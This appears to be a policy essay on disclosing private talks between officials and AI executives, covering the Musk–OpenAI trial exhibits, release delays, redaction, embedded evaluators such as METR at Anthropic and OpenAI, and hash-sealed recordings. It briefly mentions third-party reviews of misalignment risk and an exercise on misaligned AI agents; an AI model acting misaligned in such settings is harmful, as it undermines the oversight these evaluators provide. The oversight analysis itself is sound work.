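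Private conversations were central to the case because the court had to decide whether what Altman and Brockman told Musk around OpenAI's founding had created a charitable trust (Fortune, 2026). The exhibits include a June 2015 email in which Altman set out a five-part plan for an AI laboratory, and texts between Musk and Zuckerberg also became public, according to The Verge (2026). These disclosures also helped outsiders check the founders' later statements. OpenAI argued that Musk had once supported the kind of for-profit structure he was now attacking (Invezz, *Verdict delivered, cracks exposed*, 2026).

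The frankest document was Brockman's diary. The Ringer (2026) quotes him wondering when he would have a chance to "truly own my destiny". In a more important entry, from 2017, he worried that it would be a lie to say they were committed to the non-profit if they adopted a for-profit structure three months later. OpenAI complained that Musk's lawyers had quoted the diary selectively, and published longer passages. Other exhibits were mainly entertaining. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), Altman's texts with a former OpenAI executive inspired memes and parody songs, though the trial also revealed more about his brief removal by the company's board in 2023.

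The exhibits show that powerful people will write very candidly when publication seems unlikely, even though businesspeople know a court might one day demand their emails. This fits the Supreme Court's view in the Nixon case that a rare risk of disclosure does little to stop frank advice. The exhibits are much weaker evidence of how people would write under a law that made publication certain. Executives who followed the trial may also write less from now on.

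Spoken conversations left a much poorer record. Musk testified that he had once asked Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, what would happen if AI wiped out humanity. By Musk's account, Page replied that it "would be fine so long as artificial intelligence survives". It would be remarkable for the head of a leading AI company to believe this, but the evidence is Musk's memory of an argument with a business rival. Even a fairly strong disclosure law would probably not have covered the conversation, because both men were private citizens.

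Lawsuits also reveal only what the parties need for their dispute, and the parties can stop revealing it at any time. In a different case, Musk's company sued Apple and OpenAI, then settled with Apple. In September a judge refused to let even OpenAI see the settlement terms (AppleInsider's *OpenAI won't get to see terms of settlement between Apple and SpaceXAI* (2026)).

The delay made publication fairly harmless to OpenAI's business. Altman's 2015 plan was nearly 11 years old by the trial, and no competitor could have gained much from it. But the delay also made the record less useful to the public. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who oversee charities there, had let OpenAI complete its restructuring in October 2025, months before anyone outside the case could read what Brockman had written in his diary about leaving the non-profit behind.

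## Delayed release, redaction and outside inspection

Altman's 2015 plan became public through a lawsuit, so nobody chose how long the public would wait to read it. A disclosure law could set the delay in advance. It could also require early release with some passages redacted, or keep a record sealed and let a few trusted people inspect it.

### How long to wait

Delaying release protects frank talk, bargaining positions and business plans until they matter less. But it also prevents the public from reading the conversations in time to influence the decision. Institutions have chosen very different delays.

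| Record | Usual wait | When a talk on 29 September 2026 would come out |
|---|---|---|
| New Zealand cabinet papers | 30 working days after the decision | November 2026 |
| US Federal Reserve transcripts | About five years | January 2032 |
| Bank of England transcripts | Eight years | Early 2035 |
| Bank of Japan transcripts | Ten years | Early 2037 |
| British cabinet papers | 20 years | About January 2047 |
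| European Central Bank minutes | 30 years | 2056 |
| US diplomatic documents | 30 years by law, often longer in practice | 2056 or later |

New Zealand can publish quickly because it releases ministers' written proposals and decisions, not what they said to each other. Central banks also publish summaries early. The Fed releases its minutes after three weeks, and Sweden's central bank publishes its minutes, which name the speakers, within about two weeks.

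Five years is too long to withhold most conversations about AI. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it was between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true multiple could be closer to 1.3 or 3. If the rate stayed doubled, a five-year delay would span as much progress as ten years at the earlier rate.

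A Fed-style release would also come too late for voters and prosecutors. Americans will elect a new president in November 2028, more than three years before the transcript of the White House lunch would come out. Prosecutors have five years to charge most federal crimes, including bribery, so a transcript that revealed a bribe would come out a few months after that deadline.

A rough calculation helps to find a better period. Suppose that publishing a record at once would do four times as much harm as good. The harm halves every six months, as rivals catch up and negotiations end, while the benefit halves every two years. If the benefit of immediate release is 1, the net gain from release after t years is

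2^(−t/2) − 4 × 2^(−2t)

Release does more harm than good for the first 16 months. The net gain peaks at 0.30 after about two years and eight months, falls to 0.17 after five years and is almost zero after 20. These figures are invented, and the result depends heavily on how much faster the harm shrinks than the benefit. If the benefit halved every six months, as the harm does, release would always do more harm than good. This may be true of conversations about a launch next month, because few people will still care about them by the time they are safe to publish.

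A law could tie release to events instead, such as a fix for a software flaw, the launch of a model or the signing of a contract. It would also need a final date in case the event never happened.

Delayed release fails when officials miss the deadline or lose the records. The State Department has often missed its 30-year deadline for publishing diplomatic documents. When Australia opened its 2003 cabinet papers in January 2024, the public learned that the government had never given the archives 78 documents, including some about the Iraq war. The government found them, but a long delay gives people time to lose or destroy records.

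### Who decides what to cut

Redaction protects particular facts, such as a source's name or a training method, so that the rest of a record can come out sooner, but readers can't judge what is missing. The speakers could decide what to cut, as Tang's visitors partly did, or the agency that holds the record could decide, as under FOIA. Both will tend to cut too much, for the same reasons that officials classify too much.

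Congress tried a more independent reviewer in 1992, when it created a board of five people from outside government to examine records of President John F. Kennedy's assassination. Agencies had to give the board clear and convincing evidence for withholding anything, and only the president could overrule it. The board ruled on more than 27,000 documents in four years. Congress had set a deadline of October 2017 for releasing the remaining records, but Trump and then Biden postponed the release of some of them, and a large batch came out only in March 2025. A president would take part in many of the conversations covered by a disclosure law on AI, so that law should give the final decision to a court.

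Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed Anthropic's claims on behalf of METR, under terms that let the company veto the review or remove any part of it. Anthropic removed nothing. Yet a detailed Japanese account by 春夏冬 (2026), *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, describes the review as fairly unflattering. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but mainly because the models were not capable enough, not because the company's safeguards worked.

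About two weeks later METR published its assessment of how fast Anthropic's research was moving. This time the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The contrast between the two reviews makes that explanation more believable, because a company worried mainly about embarrassment would have been more likely to redact the first review. Similarly, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in an exercise on misaligned AI agents, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* noted few redactions that mattered to its conclusions.

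Redactions can mislead readers even when they are well meant. In August Anthropic told the public that AI had sped up its research by less than a factor of two. METR also read a private version of the report. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, that version was less certain and described a true figure above two as plausible. METR calculated from the private figures that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97. It concluded in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. A reader with only the public version could not have known how close the models were to that threshold. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

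METR had the right to say where redactions affected its conclusions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. A disclosure law should give its reviewers the same right. It could also require a short description in place of each redaction. American judges already sometimes let the government do this in criminal trials that involve state secrets, by giving the defence an unclassified summary instead of the document. A description such as "An executive described an unreleased product" would be more useful to readers than a black bar, without helping a competitor much.

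### Inspectors with clearance

Cleared inspectors can read a record that is too dangerous to publish. This protects secrets better than redaction does, but the public has to accept the inspectors' judgement in place of its own. Inspectors also need to be able to act on what they learn.

In July 2003 Jay Rockefeller, the senior Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, attended a secret briefing on a warrantless surveillance programme. He wrote to Vice President Cheney by hand that he could not evaluate what he had heard, because he was neither a technician nor a lawyer and could not consult his staff. He put a copy of the letter in a sealed envelope in the committee's safe. The copy later let him prove that he had objected, but the objection had no effect. The public learned of the programme from *The New York Times*, more than two years after the briefing.

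METR's staff have run into a milder form of the same problem. Planned Obsolescence recounts that METR's first red-teaming exercise inside an AI company involved a single employee, who for three weeks could not tell his own manager how it was going. When METR's findings on the industry had finally been redacted and the group could talk to more people, those people raised many considerations it had missed. A disclosure law should therefore give clearance to several inspectors with different skills and let them talk to each other.

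Inspectors general, who investigate waste and wrongdoing inside US agencies, have staff and legal powers that one senator lacks. But the White House has no inspector general, so none has a standing right to access a president's talks with AI executives. The inspectors' independence is also fragile. Trump dismissed about 17 of them in January 2025. In September, a judge ruled the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors.

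Bank supervision is the closest precedent for inspection inside a company, and 春夏冬 reports that Anthropic cites it as a model. American supervisors station examiners inside the largest banks and generally keep the findings secret. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings when it collapsed in March 2023, and its depositors had no way of knowing about them. Examiners can also grow too close to a bank. Carmen Segarra, who worked inside Goldman Sachs for the New York Fed, secretly recorded about 46 hours of meetings. In 2014 journalists broadcast excerpts in which her colleagues sounded very deferential to the bank. The New York Fed rejected her allegations, but without the recordings the public would have had little reason to take them seriously.

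### The terms at Anthropic and OpenAI

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* announced that the company had started giving employee-like access to a team from METR. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious people or was commercially sensitive. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which study how AI models behave, and Goodfire, which studies their inner workings.

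The table compares three of the arrangements.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people, with ongoing access | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
| Access | About the same as Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, monitoring records and researchers | A handful of models, selected tests, and transcripts of past training and test runs |
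| What the company can have cut | Sensitive material in agreed categories | Confidential information, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Who decides to publish | METR | Apollo Research | Transluce |

Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it decides whether a passage belongs to one of the agreed categories, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR has no access to customer data or legally privileged material, and normally none to the design of Anthropic's models. Evaluators that Anthropic trusts less get narrower access, and those in the lowest of its three tiers need its approval to publish.

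OpenAI can also ask its assessors to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* promises to report which requests for access OpenAI declined. Transluce will also send its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. This is a sensible way to make sure that someone above the executives sees the findings that the public can't.

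None of the published terms mentions the conversations of company leaders, and probably no assessor has a right to see them. This is fairly clear at OpenAI. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that "Nobody has access to internal Slack", the company's messaging system. If an OpenAI employee whom the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive talk. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo also can't publish what staff tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. OpenAI replied to NPR that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Altman had promised "employee-like access" in September,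 but Transluce says its access is not comparable.

METR's access at Anthropic is less certain. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes the standard as access comparable to that of the company's internal risk assessors. Those assessors may read some discussions in which executives take part, but they are unlikely to see Amodei's private messages to other chief executives or to the White House. Anthropic wants its most trusted evaluators to publish their own analyses of its key decisions, which will be hard if the evaluators can't see how its leaders reached those decisions. The exemption for legal advice could keep even more from evaluators, since executives can copy a lawyer into an ordinary message. In 2022 the US Justice Department accused Google of training its staff to do that.

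The assessors also have limits. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026), Gyges argues that METR is too small, has too many social ties to AI companies and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. The essay appeared a month before Anthropic set out its terms, which deal with the veto but not revocation. The complaint about size also has some merit. METR's assessment of Anthropic's pace used the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people over eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). METR took no payment for the work, which helps its independence but makes it harder to expand. Anthropic plans to propose by 15 December how governments could support evaluators like these.

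Outside inspectors are also targets for theft. In March 2026 attackers stole a key that METR used to run public models, and in May others tried to reach its internal data through an opening it had left by mistake. METR (2026) believes that the attackers got nothing sensitive. An inspector who held recordings of presidents and chief executives would be a far more tempting target.

### Sealing a recording with a hash

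A sealed recording is useful only if people can trust that nobody has altered it. Cryptographic hash functions make this possible. SHA-256, a widely used one, turns a file of any length into a number of 256 binary digits. The same file always gives the same number, but changing a single word changes about half the digits, and nobody knows how to work backwards from the number to the file.

The record-keeper computes the hash of a recording on the day of the meeting, publishes the hash and locks the recording away. Years later, anyone who receives the recording can compute its hash again. If the two hashes match, the recording has not changed since that day. To cheat, the record-keeper would have to prepare two different recordings with the same hash, which would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts. A machine making a billion billion attempts a second would need about 11 trillion years. Researchers sometimes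 find shortcuts, as they did in 2017 for an older hash function, SHA-1, so a recording that will stay sealed for decades should have hashes from two unrelated functions.

The hash also has to appear somewhere that the government can't quietly edit. In 1995 a company called Surety began printing a hash every week in the small ads of *The New York Times*, which left copies in many libraries.

A single hash of the whole recording does not work with redaction, because cutting one sentence changes the hash. The record-keeper can instead divide an hour of sound into 60 one-minute pieces, hash each piece, and publish one hash of the whole list of hashes. If a reviewer later withholds two of the minutes, the public receives the other 58 and the hashes of the missing two. Anyone can then rebuild the list, check it against the published hash, and see which minutes were withheld. Adding a secret random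 number to each piece before hashing prevents outsiders from guessing a short withheld passage and checking the guess against its hash.

Investigators could have used such a hash to check whether someone made the gap in Nixon's tape after the day of the recording. They could not have recovered the missing words from it, so the law would still have to require copies in several places.

A hash also cannot prove that the recording is complete, because it only shows whether the file has changed since the hash was computed. Someone could switch off the microphone for ten minutes, edit the sound before computing the hash, or record a staged conversation after the real one. Publishing a new hash every minute during the meeting would make editing harder, and using two recorders controlled by different parties would make it harder still. Neither measure would help if the participants agreed to talk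 away from the recorders.

### Letting AI read the archive

A broad law would cover more conversation than people could read. Suppose it covered 1,000 hours a week. At 150 words a minute, that is 9 million words a week, or about 470 million a year. It would take 21 people reading full time to read it all once. AI can transcribe and search that much speech easily. An inspector could ask it to find every time a company asked for a rule change, or to compare an official's public statements with their private ones.

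People would still need to check the results. If ten of the year's 52,000 hours contained serious wrongdoing, a model that caught 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would produce nine real cases and about 520 false alarms. A small staff could review that many, but the list should not be published unreviewed. Transcription software has also sometimes invented sentences. In a 2024 study of OpenAI's Whisper, Allison Koenecke and colleagues found made-up passages in about 1% of transcripts. Newer systems are probably better, but the sound recording should remain the official record.

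Search also makes an archive more dangerous. A thief could find in minutes what once took months, and foreign spies could piece together harmless remarks far faster. An AI model may also guess a redacted name from the surrounding sentences. So a searchable archive should stay on machines without internet access, and another office should review a log of each inspector's searches. The choice of model also matters, because an inspector who used OpenAI's model to examine OpenAI's conversations would be relying on the company under inspection.

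### A closed lunch under a tiered law

These methods work better together. Suppose the leaders and executives at Évian in June 2026 had met under a law that combined them.

| Date | What happens | Who can see it |
|---|---|---|
| 17 June 2026 | The host publishes the guest list, the start and end times, the subject and the hash of the recording | Everyone |
| From 18 June | Inspectors can listen to the sealed recording | Cleared inspectors from the participating countries |
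| By 15 July | The parties publish agreed minutes | Everyone |
| 17 June 2028 | A full transcript comes out, apart from passages that an independent reviewer still considers dangerous | Everyone |
| At any time | A court or legislature that finds cause can release a passage early | Everyone |

French law could bind the French hosts, but the other governments would need matching laws or have to accept the terms as guests. The host would encrypt the recording and split the key into three parts, any two of which would open the recording. A national archive, a court and a parliament could each hold one part, so that a thief or a government couldn't open the recording with the part from just one of them.

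Parties who have to agree on minutes will probably make them bland. An inspector should therefore compare the minutes with the recording and say publicly if they are misleading, much as METR compared Anthropic's public and private reports. If the parties can't agree on the minutes within four weeks, each should publish its own version.

The two-year wait would let Americans read the transcript before the presidential election of November 2028. It is also short enough to make some leaders cautious, since several might still be in office when it ends. For early release, "cause" should mean evidence of a crime, of a false statement to a legislature or of a serious danger that the speakers hid from the public. A legislative committee should need some votes from the minority party to order early release, because otherwise each new majority could open its predecessor's recordings without good reason.

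Suppose a newspaper receives a 40-second clip in which an executive seems to threaten to withhold a model from Europe. Today, the executive can call it a fake, and cloned voices are good enough to make that plausible. Under the tiered law, an inspector could compare the clip with the recording and state whether it was genuine and whether the context changed its meaning. If doubts remained, a court could release that minute of the recording, and anyone could check it against the published hash. The law would handle this case well, but it might encourage leaks, because a guest who wanted a passage released early could leak a fragment of it to pressure the court into releasing the rest.

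A refusal to attend is harder to deal with. If a chief executive declined an invitation because the meeting would be recorded, the host could publish the refusal and the reason, and governments could decline to hold any other meeting with the company about AI policy until it accepted the rules. The European Commission's ban on meeting unregistered lobbyists works in a similar way. These measures should be enough to persuade a company that wants contracts or export licences, but they would not work on a foreign president. If Xi refused to be recorded, the host would sensibly give up the recording rather than the meeting. The law could allow this as long as the host announced who had asked for the exemption and still published minutes.

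The worst case is a side conversation that nobody records. After a recorded lunch, a president and an executive might walk onto the terrace for five minutes, where the executive asks for relief from an export control. The lunch recording would still match its hash, because it is genuine. Honest people would comply with a duty to write down any official business within two days, but dishonest people could ignore it. Inspectors could question the two separately under oath, or notice that the government eased the control a month later, but if they kept to the same story, they would probably get away with it. If the favour was worth $100 million and the company put the chance of discovery at 5%, the penalty would have to exceed $2 billion for the expected loss to outweigh the gain. By comparison, JPMorgan paid $200 million for years of missing messages.
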